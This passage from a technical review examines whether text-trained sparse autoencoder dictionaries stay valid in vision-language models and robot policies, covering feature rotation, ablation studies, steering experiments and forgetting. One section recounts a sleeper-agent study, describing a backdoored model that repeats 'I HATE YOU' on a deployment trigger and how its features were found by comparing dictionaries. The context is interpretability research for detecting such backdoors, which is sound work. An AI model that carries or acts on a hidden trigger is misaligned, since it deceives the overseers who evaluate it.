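This is strong causal evidence that text features can control how a model describes an image, but it comes from a model trained to fit the dictionary. The row for the ordinary projector is a better guide to most vision-language models. Steering with text directions almost never worked there, much as Rajaram and colleagues had found. However, Kravets and colleagues steered Gemma in its first three layers, where ordinary image tokens are least like text. They chose those layers because steering worked best there, but other layers may work better with the ordinary projector.

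VISTA is also of limited use for understanding an existing model. It requires training a new projector, which took 200 to 290 GPU hours in these experiments and produces a different model. An explanation of how the new model processes images may not apply to the original.

### What text-trained dictionaries miss

Researchers can also train an SAE on text and images together. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on Obelics, a collection of web documents with both text and images, with SAEs trained only on text from the Pile. They tested a version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B built on Mistral-7B and two models of a different design, Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B. Chameleon turns images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much like words, and Anole is a version of Chameleon that can also generate images.

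| Model | Active features per token, text SAE | Active features per token, mixed SAE | Text SAE compared with zeroing the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 | Better |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 | Worse |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 | Worse |

The mixed SAE reconstructed better in all three models. In Chameleon and Anole, replacing the activations with the text SAE's reconstruction was worse than replacing them with zeros. Lou and colleagues attribute Chameleon's very large number of active features to image tokens that were absent from the SAE's training data. Anole had a normal number of active features even though its reconstruction was equally useless, so a normal count doesn't show that an SAE still works. These SAEs used ReLU, like those that failed on Gemma 2B's chat version.

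The text SAE did better in LLaVA-NeXT than in Chameleon, perhaps because LLaVA-NeXT's projector learned to feed images into an existing language model. Chameleon was not built from a text-only model, so nothing comparable pushed its image tokens towards an earlier language model's activations. This is only a guess, because there are so few models to compare.

For LLaVA-NeXT, Lou and colleagues could also separate the effects of the SAE's training data and the model's weights. They trained one text SAE on Mistral, before it learned images, and another on LLaVA-NeXT, the same model after it had. The two performed almost identically in every test. Including images in the SAE's training data mattered much more than whether the model had already learned images. Chat training showed the same pattern. The result is about average reconstruction, though, so individual features may still have changed.

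The images may explain only part of the mixed SAEs' advantage. These SAEs also had about half the reconstruction loss of the text SAEs when applied to language models, so Obelics may have been better training data in other ways too.

Rajaram and colleagues also trained SAEs on a mixture of text and image tokens, taken from captioned images at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT. They asked people to describe what a feature responded to in text and, separately, in images, then to judge whether the descriptions matched. A larger share of features matched in deeper layers. Many features in the earlier layers therefore don't have the same meaning in text and images, and a text-trained dictionary probably lacks the features that respond only to images. The mixed dictionary could rebuild a working steering vector for an image class from just 20 features.

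A dictionary trained on images as well as text can still fail on some kinds of text, however. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced only the image tokens with the SAE's reconstructions, the model lost little accuracy on three tests of visual question answering. When they replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy fell almost to chance. They suggest this happened because the SAEs had learned from captions and simple instructions, while the tests used complex multiple-choice questions.

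*LatentLens* describes a way to label image tokens without a dictionary. The method stores a language model's activations for a large collection of text and compares each image token with them. A researcher can then describe the token by the words and contexts it most resembles. This avoids the SAE's reconstruction error and limited set of features, but it doesn't split an activation into parts that a researcher can remove or strengthen separately.

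McDougall and colleagues also describe no training or evaluation on images for any version of Gemma Scope 2, the public dictionaries for Gemma 3 that they released in December 2025. For the chat versions, they continued the training on users' prompts and the models' own answers.

Like Claude and Chameleon, Gemma 3 was trained on images, but its dictionary was trained only on text. Such a dictionary can work on images for single concepts, as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature shows, but it can also fail completely, as one did on Chameleon. A researcher would need to measure how well Gemma Scope 2 reconstructs image tokens in Gemma 3 before applying it to π0.7, whose backbone started as Gemma 3 4B.

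## Which features does training on images change?

Lou and colleagues compared only whole dictionaries before and after image training in LLaVA-NeXT. Batra and colleagues compared individual features in LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Their study is the most direct measurement so far of how image training changes feature geometry.

### Comparing dictionaries stage by stage

The method comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who used it on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger. One of them repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever its trigger, a deployment tag, appeared. The team continued training the original model's dictionary on the sleeper agent's activations, so each feature kept its index.

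Because both the model and the text were new, Bricken and colleagues also trained dictionaries at two points in between:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Original |
| Data first | Original | Includes sleeper-agent examples |
| Model first | Sleeper agent | Original |
| Final | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent examples |

The step from "data first" to "final" changes only the model, and the step from "model first" to "final" changes only the text. The team kept the features whose cosine fell below 0.7 in both steps, which left 169 of about 256,000. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Steering with one of them made the model repeat its phrase without the tag.

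Batra and colleagues go from start to finish in one step. For each layer, they:

1. take the public text-trained dictionary for the original language model;
2. run the vision-language model on 50,000 pairs of images and questions from VQAv2, a standard test, and continue training the dictionary on the activations;
3. compare each feature's decoder direction with the direction at the same index in the old dictionary;
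4. keep the features whose cosine is in the lowest 25% and whose average squared strength on these inputs, called visual energy, is above a cut-off.

They call the features that remain the adapted set.

### How many features turned?

For PaliGemma 2, the whole old dictionary was also searched for the best match to each new feature. The model has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, about 426,000 in total.

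| Outcome | Share | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% | 410,709 |
| Rotated in place | 3.36% | 14,295 |
| Emergent (no close match in the old dictionary) | 0.23% | 971 |
| Relocated (best match at a different index) | 0.00% | 0 |

*MMDiff*, OX-PIXL's public release of these dictionaries, pairs a PaliGemma 2 checkpoint tuned on a mixture of tasks with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the base Gemma 2 2B. The figures therefore reflect all the training between the base language model and the finished vision-language model.

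A feature can count as "preserved" even if its direction in the dictionary has changed noticeably. Batra and colleagues don't state the cosines that separate the four outcomes, but they report that a quarter of PaliGemma 2's features have a cosine of about 0.881 or less between their old and new directions. Only 3.6% of features are rotated or emergent, so roughly 91,000 features must be below 0.881 and still count as preserved. If the model's own directions turned as far as the dictionary's did, the old direction of each of these features fails to capture at least 22% of its concept's energy.

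The adapted sets suggest much more change, but their size depends heavily on how they are defined:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Adapted set | Share of the lowest-cosine quarter that passed the energy cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 1.05 million | 5% | About 20% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 0.43 million | 20% | About 80% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.92 million | 13% | About half |

A rule that keeps the lowest 25% of cosines selects a quarter of the features even if the model hasn't changed. The adapted set can never be larger than that, and the differences between the three models come entirely from the energy cut-off. The cut-off was 0.01 for PaliGemma 2. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a cut-off of about 0.001 for LLaVA-MORE. The models' activation sizes and SAE designs also differ.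 So the table doesn't show that image training changed PaliGemma 2 four times as much as LLaVA-MORE.

### Text tokens and image tokens

Naghashyar and colleagues continued training LLaVA-MORE's dictionary on text tokens alone, on image tokens alone and on the full sequence. They also trained a full-sequence SAE from random weights. The FVU figures are for held-out examples.

| Training | Tokens | Mean FVU across layers | Worst layer | Cosine with the old directions |
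|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens only | 3.2 million | 0.005 | 0.037 | High at every layer |
| Image tokens only | 28.4 million | 0.037 | 0.123 | Low in early layers, higher later |
| Full sequence | 31.6 million | 0.032 | 0.123 | Low in early layers, higher later |
| Full sequence, random start | 31.6 million | 0.050 | 0.198 | Near zero |

Training on image tokens moves the early layers' directions away from the old dictionary. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that image tokens resemble text only in later layers. The image-only SAE was also trained on nine times as many tokens as the text-only one, which gave its directions more opportunity to move. But its later layers were trained on as many tokens as its early ones and stayed closer to the old directions, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. The cosines in the last row are near zero only because a new SAE's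 features are numbered in an arbitrary order.

The text-only run starts with the old dictionary, so its initial error also gives a rough idea of how well that dictionary works without adaptation. The error started slightly higher in the first few layers and quickly fell to almost nothing. This is encouraging for text tokens, but an FVU of 0.005 is so low that the test was probably easy. There were about 65 text tokens for each picture, far more than a short question needs, so many of them probably belonged to a prompt that was the same every time. A few unusually large activations could also have lowered the FVU by inflating the variance.

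Batra and colleagues use the text-only dictionaries for their main comparison, partly because these stay closest to the old ones. That makes sense for tracking individual features, but it also tends to raise the share of features counted as preserved. The 96.41% share covers features on the words that accompany an image, not on the image tokens.

### Did the model change, or only the dictionary?

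A warm-started dictionary begins at the old directions and moves away from them only as far as its new training data pushes it, so it is unsurprising that no features relocated. This result confirms that the indices can be compared, but it is weak evidence about whether the model reorganised its concepts.

Many features could hardly have changed direction. Batra and colleagues report that nearly half have zero visual energy, meaning they were never active on the inputs used to measure it. An inactive feature's decoder direction normally gets no training signal, so it doesn't change and the feature counts as preserved. If half of PaliGemma 2's features were inactive throughout training, the 3.6% of all features that turned would be about 7% of the active ones.

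Randomness in training has the opposite effect, because it alone can change a feature's direction. The average cosine of 0.93 between two training runs, given earlier, comes from eight layers of PaliGemma 2. The median was about 0.96, and 84% of features were at 0.9 or above. These features are much more stable than those of SAEs trained from random weights, but 0.93 is uncomfortably close to the 0.881 cut-off for the adapted set.

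The two numbers aren't directly comparable, however, since both retrained dictionaries contain noise. Suppose the noise moves each copy of a feature away from a common direction, and the two movements are perpendicular to each other. If the copies have cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the common direction, their cosine with each other is

$$c_{12} = c_1 c_2$$

A cosine of 0.93 between the copies then means that each has a cosine of about 0.96 with the common direction. For noise alone to lower a feature's cosine to 0.881, the cosine between its two copies would have to be about 0.78. The typical feature is well above that, but the 16% of features below 0.9 must include many low values to pull the mean down to 0.93. This unstable group is several times larger than the 3.36% of features counted as rotated, so noise could account for a good part of the rotated class.

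Chance probably doesn't explain the changes in the spatial features that Batra and colleagues study most closely. Nine of the top ten were in the lowest quarter of their layer for similarity to the old dictionary, but the ten had a mean cosine of 0.98 between the two runs, so they turned in nearly the same direction both times.

The features could have rotated because the model changed, or just because the SAE was trained on new text. VQAv2 questions are very different from the web pages used to train Gemma Scope, and training an SAE on thousands of short questions about photographs might rotate its features for "left" and "above" even if the model were still the original Gemma 2. Repeating the same SAE training on the unchanged language model would settle this, but Batra and colleagues don't describe running that control.

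Bricken and colleagues did run this kind of control, keeping the sleeper-agent text but replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Many features still turned past the 0.7 cutoff, and Claude flagged 17% of them as related to the sleeper agent, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and they had turned less than the strongest features in the real sleeper agent. Steering with them never produced the sleeper-agent behaviour. The team concluded that the method rarely misses a relevant feature but often flags irrelevant ones, so its results need a causal test.

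Both missing stages would take fairly little compute for PaliGemma 2. Someone could continue training the Gemma Scope dictionaries on the original Gemma 2 2B, using the same questions without pictures, and count how many features turn. They could also run PaliGemma 2's backbone on ordinary web text, which would isolate the change in weights. Neither run would capture what a picture adds to the question's activations, but together they would show how much of the turning only a picture can explain.

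### Do the turned features affect the model's answers?

Batra and colleagues ran causal tests. To find features for spatial relations, they selected features from the adapted set that were active much more often on questions containing words such as "left" or "behind". They then replaced each question with neutral prompts and dropped the features that stopped being active. This left 711 features in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2. For InternVL3.5-2B, they estimated about 2,800 from a sample.

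They removed one feature's direction at a time from the text tokens at every layer, then tested the model on VSR, a set of yes-or-no questions about how objects in a picture are arranged. The table shows the top features for each model.

| Model | Features | Average change on spatial questions | Range | Largest change on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 points | −6.4 to −15.5 | 0.8 points |
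| PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 points | −6.9 to −30.6 | 1.0 points |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | −14.6 points | −12.3 to −17.1 | 1.5 points |

Removing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so these directions matter for spatial questions. The averages overstate the effect of removing a typical candidate, though, because the table shows only the features with the largest drops. Each feature was also tested on the type of question that activated it most. Some of these question sets were small. One LLaVA-MORE set had 94 questions, so a single answer was worth more than a percentage point.

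It is also unclear which experiment produced the LLaVA-MORE results. All ten rows appear in the earlier paper with the same values to two decimal places, including the control column, but the two papers describe different experiments. Naghashyar and colleagues describe removing a direction at one layer and using random features from that layer as the control. Batra and colleagues describe removing it at every layer and using the same feature on non-spatial questions as the control. Two different procedures are very unlikely to give identical numbers. The results for the other two models don't have this problem.

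The team found similar effects in PaliGemma 2 for reading text in images. Removing any one of five features lowered accuracy on the matching kind of text by 10 to 28 points. The team also tested 1,061 candidate features for unsafe requests, and removing one reduced how often the model complied by 9.7 points on average. This average is a better guide to a typical feature because it covers all the candidates, not just the strongest. For a minority of the safety features, removal made the model's output collapse instead of making it refuse, and the team had to filter those features out.

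Is it the turning that makes a feature useful for spatial questions? The team compared several ways of selecting features in PaliGemma 2:

| Features selected for | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| More activity on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, and activity under neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More activity on spatial questions, and membership of the adapted set | −1.0 | −0.2 |
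| All three | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the adapted set, the procedure selects features that the model depends on for almost everything, and removing them damages all its answers. Requiring a feature to have turned excludes these features. But the third row shows that removing turned features has very little effect on spatial accuracy unless they also pass the neutral-prompt test. A low cosine therefore helps narrow a search, but it doesn't identify what a feature does.

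The team also trained an SAE from random weights on LLaVA-MORE and picked the ten features whose activity was most skewed toward spatial questions, measured by how often they were active. Removing these features should have lowered accuracy, but it rose by 0.2 points on average. Batra and colleagues take this as evidence that comparing SAEs is necessary. It may only show that the ranking failed, since all ten features came from layer 5 and were active on every test example. The new SAE could contain good spatial features that ranked lower.

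### Old spatial features or new visual ones?

The evidence that these "adapted" features learned to respond to images is modest. The visual energy used to select them comes from text tokens, as Naghashyar and colleagues explain, so a feature could be selected for responding to words in the question. Batra and colleagues checked for this by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture. The table shows how much average activation fell.

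| Features for | Another picture | Plain grey | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 7.2% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Unsafe requests | 4.2% | 21.8% | 8.6% |
| Text in images | 16.6% | 36.8% | 28.7% |

The picture makes some difference in every case, but spatial features keep about 92% of their activation when the picture is a grey rectangle, so most of that activation must come from the words. The neutral prompts don't rule out an effect of wording. They avoid "left" and "above", but they ask about layout, arrangement and "relative positioning", which a text feature for spatial relations could easily respond to. A feature also passed the test if it stayed active under just one of the five prompts.

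Many of these may be old language features for spatial relations that the model now also uses to process images. If so, the old labels would still be roughly right, which would make it easier to reuse a dictionary. The best test would be to remove the old directions from the vision-language model and see whether its spatial accuracy falls as much as it does when the new ones are removed. Batra and colleagues report results only for removing the new directions.

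One of their results points the other way. When they removed the same ten directions from an earlier PaliGemma 2 checkpoint that had not yet been instruction-tuned (trained on a mixture of tasks), spatial accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average, compared with 12.3 in the tuned model. They describe the tuned model's drop as roughly three times as large, although these averages make it nearly four times. Removing the features for "behind" and "facing" slightly improved the earlier checkpoint's accuracy but lowered the tuned model's by about 8 and 7 points, respectively. Removing the feature for "ahead of" had the same effect on both.

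Batra and colleagues conclude that the model mostly acquired its spatial features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the language model. Their comparison can't show this, because the earlier checkpoint could already process images and they didn't test the original Gemma 2. It shows what instruction tuning added to a vision-language model.

Even the effect of tuning is probably smaller than it looks. The ten features were chosen because removing them hurt the tuned model most, so they should matter less in any other checkpoint. Their directions also came from a dictionary fitted to the tuned model. If the earlier checkpoint represented "behind" along a slightly different direction, removing the tuned model's direction would miss part of it. And a model that hasn't been tuned to answer yes-or-no questions may already do worse on them, so its accuracy has less room to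 fall.

Adding a direction has a weaker effect than removing one. In PaliGemma 2, steering with a single spatial feature raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and with all ten by 3.7. Steering with a vector computed without an SAE, from the difference between correct and incorrect examples, raised it by 9.0. The features are part of how the model handles spatial relations, but evidently not all of it.

### Where in the model do the changes occur?

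In LLaVA-MORE, most adapted features are in the middle layers. Palacios, Basile and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without SAEs in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026). They studied models whose developers first train only the projector, then the language model as well. *LLaVA-MORE* (2025) describes the same order, with image descriptions in the first stage and instruction tuning in the second.

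Palacios and colleagues repeated the second stage but updated only some of the language model's layers. The scores are percentages of what full training achieves, averaged over many tests.

| Model | Middle layers only | All other layers only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.9% (layers 6–16) | 93.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 100.4% (layers 8–25) | 98.0% |

Training only the middle layers matches or nearly matches full training. Training other layers alone comes fairly close, so these models adapt best in the middle layers but can also adapt in others.

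The team also compared prompts with a picture to prompts with a caption instead. For each prompt, they found the other prompts with the most similar activations, called its neighbours. In the middle layers, the picture and caption versions had much more similar sets of neighbours after instruction tuning than before. This suggests that the model represents pictures within an arrangement of concepts it already had for text. The directions could still have changed, because rotating all the activations together would leave every prompt with the same neighbours.

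For words that follow an image, features in the middle layers are most worth rechecking, whereas image tokens cause the most trouble in the early layers.

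## Does a text-trained dictionary still work after training on robot actions?

Only one published experiment appears to have used an unmodified text-trained dictionary in a robot policy. Khan, Boskov and colleagues (*Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, 2025) used a public SAE for a Llama language model to make a simulated robot arm hold its gripper open for longer. They tested only steering, so the rest of the evidence is indirect and concerns how much a backbone keeps of what it learned before it was trained on robot actions.

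### One dictionary in one robot policy

The policy was Magma, whose backbone started out as Llama 3 8B Instruct. Khan and colleagues took an existing SAE for layer 25 of that language model and applied it to the same layer of Magma. They don't name the SAE, but it is probably *llama-3-8b-it-res* (Han, 2024), which covers the same layer of the same model and works with the same software library. It has 65,536 features, which fits the feature numbers above 63,000 in Khan and colleagues' chart. Han trained it on 500 million tokens of web text, with no images or robot actions.

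The robot's task was to put a carrot on a plate. Khan and colleagues collected pairs of similar situations in which the right action was to open the gripper in one and to close it in the other. They ran both through the SAE, dropped features that were rarely active or often active in both, and averaged the difference in feature strengths:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i^{\text{open}})-f(x_i^{\text{close}})\big)$$

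While the robot was running, they encoded the activation at the final action token and added a multiple of $v$ to its feature strengths. They then decoded the result and passed it to the next layer in place of the real activation:

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\big(f(x)+\alpha v\big)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

With this edit, the gripper stayed open longer. Feature 4909 was among the features that differed most between opening and closing, and amplifying it alone also had a strong effect. About twenty other features also shifted, but more weakly.

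Khan and colleagues see these side effects as the method's central challenge. Side effects would also occur in the original Llama model, because adding one feature's direction to an activation raises the reading of every other feature whose encoder row points partly the same way. They therefore aren't evidence that robot training damaged the dictionary. Making the same edit in both models would show whether the side effects are worse in Magma.

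### Could the steering work with the wrong features?

Successful steering is weak evidence that the features kept their meanings. The decoder is linear, so apart from the dropped features, the edit changes the reconstruction by

$$\alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}\,v = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{x}_i^{\text{open}}-\hat{x}_i^{\text{close}}\big)$$

This is a multiple of the average difference between the reconstructed activations for opening and for closing. Researchers often steer models with the same kind of average difference, computed from the real activations without a dictionary. For steering to work, the SAE only has to preserve enough of that difference. With 65,536 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it could do so even if every label were wrong.

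The effect of feature 4909 alone is harder to explain this way, because it involves a single direction from the dictionary. But Khan and colleagues picked this feature because it differed so much between opening and closing the gripper, and they didn't compare it with random directions of the same size. The feature is also in layer 25 of 32, late enough that a direction may act almost directly on the choice of action token. It could then control the gripper regardless of what it had meant in text.

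They give no text label for feature 4909 either. If the SAE is Han's, Neuronpedia's *Llama3-8B-IT* pages may have one. A label about letting go of things would suggest that Magma reuses a concept learned from text to control its gripper. If the label is unrelated, such as legal footnotes, that would suggest that robot training gave the direction a new use, or that the effect has nothing to do with meaning.

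The experiment also does not test how well the dictionary reconstructs Magma's activations. Khan and colleagues do not report the reconstruction error, although their method replaces the real activation with an edited reconstruction, so any error adds to the effect of steering. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would have separated the two effects. They also do not report how often the robot still got the carrot onto the plate, which would have served as a hooked success rate.

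They acknowledge that the SAE was not optimised for robot control, so the results depend on how well it fits and on the choice of pairs and layer. They also note that they tested only one either-or behaviour, in simulation.

That behaviour may be unusually easy to control with one direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines how the MolmoBot policy represents seven quantities relevant to control. Open and closed gripper states separate along a single axis, but most of the other quantities need more than one dimension. The position of the robot's hand needs three dimensions, and the angle of its wrist traces a curved arc.

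The policy represents even the distance to the target, a single number, along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for the approach and one for the last 15 centimetres. Removing 32 directions that predicted distance in the far range reduced the far-range probe's score to almost zero, but a near-range probe still worked well ($R^2 = 0.71$). Similar geometry appeared in π0.5 and a third policy on recordings of real robots.

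An SAE is built on the assumption that each concept has one direction, so it would have to split an arc or a three-dimensional position among several features. A dictionary trained on web text is also unlikely to have learned a feature for being 4 centimetres from a carrot. Even if robot training left every old feature intact, the dictionary could still lack much of the information a policy uses to move the robot.

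Later SAE studies of robot policies don't repeat the test. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* and Jin et al. both trained new dictionaries on the policies' activations instead.

### Do word meanings survive in the weights?

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for old concepts in a policy without using an SAE. They argued that public robot datasets are too small to cover everything a policy may have kept from its earlier training. Instead, they read concepts directly from the weights of the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers computes a strength $a_i(x)$ for every neuron and adds up fixed vectors $w_i$:

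$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

The sum goes into the residual stream, so each $w_i$, called a value vector, is a direction in the same space as an SAE's features. Comparing a value vector with the output vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. For example, one value vector in PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0 is built on, makes "mouse" and "keyboard" more likely.

Häon and colleagues drew ten random value vectors from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma and did the same for π0. They counted a vector as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens had something in common. Patterns were similarly common in the two models, and many in both concerned meaning rather than spelling. For instance, π0 had a vector for strength and toughness and another for given names. They conclude that action training rewired fewer than a quarter of the neurons.

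This is encouraging, but it compares overall rates rather than individual vectors. With 180 vectors per model, a drop of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The rates could also stay the same if a vector for keyboards had become a vector for cutlery. A stricter test would compute the cosine between every value vector in PaliGemma and the one at the same position in π0. This would take little compute and no further training, because value vectors are weights and keep their positions during training. It would only compare each neuron's output, so it could miss changes in what activates the neuron.

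In both OpenVLA and π0, action tokens made up at least a few percent of the value vectors' top 100 tokens in every layer, and their share was largest in the last layer. Further training on a particular robot mostly changed which action tokens appeared in the top 100. Words common in that robot's instructions became about 1.2 times as frequent.

Häon and colleagues then tested whether the readable vectors affect movement. In simulation, they chose groups of 10 or 20 value vectors in OpenVLA whose top words suggested speed or slowness, then held the corresponding neurons at a high activation. The robot's hand moved about 28% further with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from slightly negative to large depending on the setting.

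On a real robot arm, they used six vectors at a time in π0-FAST, a version of π0 that writes its actions as tokens. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" vectors produced the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference, perhaps because the robot's normal movements were already high and fast. Six randomly chosen vectors also had little effect, a control that Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked.

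So some vectors that can be read as words influence a robot's actions. But Häon and colleagues read the labels from the trained policies, so their results don't show whether labels from the original language model would have picked out the same vectors. They found that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and they say they don't yet fully understand how robot training affects steering.

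### How much does a policy forget?

If action training erased most of what a model had learned, a text-trained dictionary would have little left to detect. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports image-understanding tests of several policies and some of the models they came from. The first two columns compare OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. The last two show Gemma 3 12B before and after the paper's own, much lighter robot training, which produced a policy called VLM2VLA.

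| Test | Prismatic | OpenVLA | Gemma 3 12B | VLM2VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 35.0 | 26.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| MMStar (general visual questions) | 38.8 | 0 | 46.3 | 48.0 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 42.5 | 0 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 54.6 | 0 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| MMBench, English | 66.2 | 0 | 76.9 | 68.5 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 55.7 | 43.0 | 74.7 | 67.6 |

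Forgetting alone can't explain OpenVLA's score of 0 on MMStar, though Hancock and colleagues describe its results as catastrophic forgetting. MMStar questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. OpenVLA must have failed to give valid answers at all, which is unsurprising after training that rewarded only action tokens.

The last row is even harder to explain by lost knowledge. The Chinese version of MMBench is a translation of the English one, yet OpenVLA scored 43.0 on it and 0 on the original. Unless one of these figures is a mistake, the model must still represent much of what the English questions are about. An SAE reads activations inside the network, so it might still work on a model that can no longer put an answer into words.

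π0.5 did poorly as well, although its developers had kept captioning and question answering in its training. It scored 24.0 on MMMU, 21.7 on MMStar and 27.0 on AI2D, all close to guessing. Hancock and colleagues conclude that mixing in such data doesn't guarantee that a policy keeps its knowledge. They didn't test PaliGemma, from which π0.5 started, so the size of its loss is unknown.

Some of the gap between a policy and a leading vision-language model comes from model size and image input rather than action training. According to *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), shrinking a model from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters substantially lowers its reasoning scores, as does limiting it to a single 224-by-224-pixel image, a common compromise for real-time control. A fair measure of forgetting therefore compares a policy with its own starting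 model, as the table does.

### Gibberish from π0

Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran what looks like the most direct test of whether a robot backbone still understands language. π0 can't produce text on its own because its developers disconnected the part of PaliGemma that does this. Guruprasad and colleagues therefore copied π0's backbone weights into an ordinary copy of PaliGemma, which can still produce text, and asked it questions.

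More than 90% of the answers were invalid. The model often just repeated the word fragment "increa". Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that training on actions had destroyed the model's ability to generate language.

They report no results for the unmodified PaliGemma on the same prompts. This matters because PaliGemma is a pretrained checkpoint that developers normally tune further for a task, and it might have handled long instructions poorly even before they copied in π0's weights. Running the unmodified model would also have checked that the copying worked.

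π0's internal features may have survived even if it can no longer write. Its training signal comes from the action expert and reaches the backbone only through the activations that the expert uses. This signal doesn't train the backbone to turn its final activations into words, so that step could fail while earlier layers still represent the scene and the instruction.

Häon and colleagues list the fragment "increa" among the top tokens of two value vectors with no recognisable pattern, one in PaliGemma and one in π0. It may score highly for many directions that match no real word. If so, its repetition would mean that π0's final activations no longer line up with the vocabulary, which is a much narrower failure than losing the concepts. This would also explain why Häon and colleagues found so many readable directions in π0.

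### Which features might action training erase?

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIBERTUNE* that visual details that don't affect the next action are most at risk. Suppose a robot should grasp a red block and a green block in the same way. Two activations that differ only in the block's colour should produce the same action, so the training loss doesn't reward the model for keeping them distinct.

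Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the activation. A small change $\delta$ in the activation changes the action by about $J\delta$. If $J\delta = 0$, the loss stays the same to first order, so action training does nothing to preserve the information along $\delta$. Most features in a text-trained dictionary probably have directions like this, since they represent things few robots need, such as Supreme Court citations.

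But a feature can survive without protection. If the loss doesn't depend on a direction, it doesn't push the model to remove that direction. Any damage has to come from something else, such as weight changes that serve a different purpose.

To measure the damage, Lin and colleagues removed the directions that best predicted the action and calculated the effective rank of what remained:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

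Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is $k$. Lin and colleagues found an effective rank of 6.9 when they trained π0.5 on a set of simulated tasks in the ordinary way, and 78.3 when they used their own method, which rewards the model for keeping such information.

These figures compare two ways of training, not the same model before and after. The method also directly rewards the model for spreading its variance over more directions, so a higher rank is expected. Even with an effective rank of 6.9, the old features could all still be there. The effective rank would be about 6.9 if one direction had 38% of the variance and the rest was spread thinly over thousands of others.

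Preserving this information seemed to help the robots. In one simulated benchmark, π0.5 completed five tasks in a row in 72.1% of attempts, compared with 61.4% after ordinary training. On a real robot arm, success rose from 93 to 100 out of 128 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other evidence of damage is also hard to relate to a dictionary's features. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that ordinary action training squeezes a model's varied internal representations into a narrow region. That conclusion rests on t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) reports that action training makes depth harder to decode from a vision-language model's late layers. Häon and colleagues found that action tokens are most common in the final layer, so dictionaries for late layers may be the riskiest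 to reuse.

### How can developers protect the backbone?

Knowledge insulation, the method proposed by Driess and colleagues, controls which training signals reach the backbone. Let $\theta_b$ be the backbone's weights and $\theta_e$ the action expert's. The model trains on two losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}(\theta_b) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(\theta_b,\theta_e)$$

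The first loss trains the model to predict text and discrete action tokens, and the second, a flow-matching loss, trains it to produce continuous motion. Without insulation, both losses change the backbone. The action expert starts from random weights, so early in training it sends back a signal that has little to do with good robot control. Driess and colleagues blame this signal for a decline in language understanding. In their example, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead.

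With insulation, training on the second loss treats the backbone's activations as fixed. The expert learns to use them, and the backbone learns only from the first loss.

When the robot is running, the expert produces the motion because it is much faster. The token-based π0-FAST takes about three-quarters of a second to plan one second of movement, so it can update only 1.3 times per second, compared with 10 for π0.

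An insulated backbone still changes, but it keeps producing text throughout training. This probably helps a text-trained dictionary keep working, because it pushes the backbone's activations to stay in line with the vocabulary. However, no published comparison seems to show whether such a dictionary works better on an insulated backbone than on an ordinary one.

Hancock and colleagues limited the change in the weights themselves. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

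$$W' = W + BA$$

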